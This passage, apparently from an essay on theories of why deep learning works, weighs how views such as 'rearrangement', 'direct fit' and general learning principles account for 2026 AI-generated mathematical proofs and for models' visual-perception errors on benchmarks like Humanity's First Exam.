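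Empiricists can also object that comparing a model with a child is unfair, because the child starts with the results of evolution. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* describes DNA as nature's counterpart to a pretrained model. But the human genome has about three billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while Hasson and colleagues estimate that the brain has over 100 trillion adjustable connections. The genes can't specify these connections one by one, so whatever is inborn must have a fairly short description. Either a compact grammar or a general learning rule would be short enough.

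### What the new proofs mean for these theories

The AI proofs of 2026 are hardest to explain on the view that models only rearrange what people gave them. Farrell and colleagues expected large models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new, and no existing text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Their best reply is that reorganizing knowledge can produce discoveries. They wrote in 2025 that large models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human". The proof also relied on a library of results that people had built. But every proof, including those that people write, combines permitted steps. If any new combination counts as rearrangement, human mathematicians only rearrange too, and the theory no longer distinguishes models from intelligent agents. To keep that distinction, its defenders need to name something that rearrangement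 can't achieve, such as inventing a concept that opens up a new field.

Defenders of direct fit can reply similarly. Each step of a proof may resemble steps in the training data even if the whole proof resembles nothing there. Without checking, a chain of 1,000 steps that are each right 99% of the time has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being entirely right. A checker such as Lean lets the system find a faulty step and try again. On this reading, the proofs show how far local fitting can go with exact feedback. Direct fit would then predict failure on problems that require even one step unlike anything in the data.

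Defenders of general principles see the proofs as good evidence that networks can learn methods that extend far beyond their training examples. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* is more cautious and describes current models as learning distributions and drawing inductive inferences from them. It excludes systems with built-in formal verification from this description, so on its account the model could be making good guesses while Lean does the deduction. But Lean only accepts or rejects arguments, and something still had to find the right one among an enormous number of wrong ones.

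Under Chollet's definition, a proof demonstrates skill, and how strongly it indicates intelligence depends on how much training and search went into it.

### Mistakes that people rarely make

The same generation of models makes mistakes on tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and those within a family differ only in details. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average fell to about 86%.

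Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's models, from low to high reasoning effort raised its score for consistent answers by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 on visual ones.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test group had failed it, and 58% of the final questions included an image, so the 73% figure doesn't show how often models misread ordinary pictures. But the weakness also appears outside their selection. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models reached only 65.6%, even with three attempts at each question.

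These results are awkward for the view that deep learning has captured a single general principle, since such a principle should help with mugs as well as theorems. The best reply is that a principle of learning doesn't guarantee equal skill at everything. People are uneven too, and in the trials for Humanity's First Exam they were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Ma and his co-authors could add that models gain little from keeping track of every mug if they don't have to regenerate the picture. If that is right, models trained for self-consistency should make fewer such mistakes, which can be tested.

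Those who credit the data for deep learning's success can point out that people write proofs down in detail but rarely record what anyone can see at a glance. Pictures also vary in too many ways to sample densely, since even ten identical objects can be arranged in 100 positions in about 17 trillion ways. Some of the model's errors look like failed interpolation. In 8% of its wrong answers, it solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise.

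But a model that simply lacked data for a skill should fail a whole family of questions. Among the 12 best models, only one question caused trouble in most of the families with any failure. Different models also tended to fail the same question, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. So the trouble seems to come from particular details of a picture that the models share difficulty handling, more than from a missing skill.

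The match answer best fits the comparison between people and models. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models showed the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. People and models did not answer identical sets of questions, and all the questions came from a search for model failures, which may exaggerate the contrast. The contrast is still what one would expect if people and models bring different biases and experience to the same tasks, since people inherit a visual system with a long evolutionary history and the models were trained on more mathematics than anyone could read.

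This explanation is easy to give after the fact, but it makes a testable prediction. If the models' difficulty comes from how they process pictures, most of the visual errors should disappear when they receive the same scene as a list of objects and their positions. If the errors remain, the difficulty lies in the reasoning.
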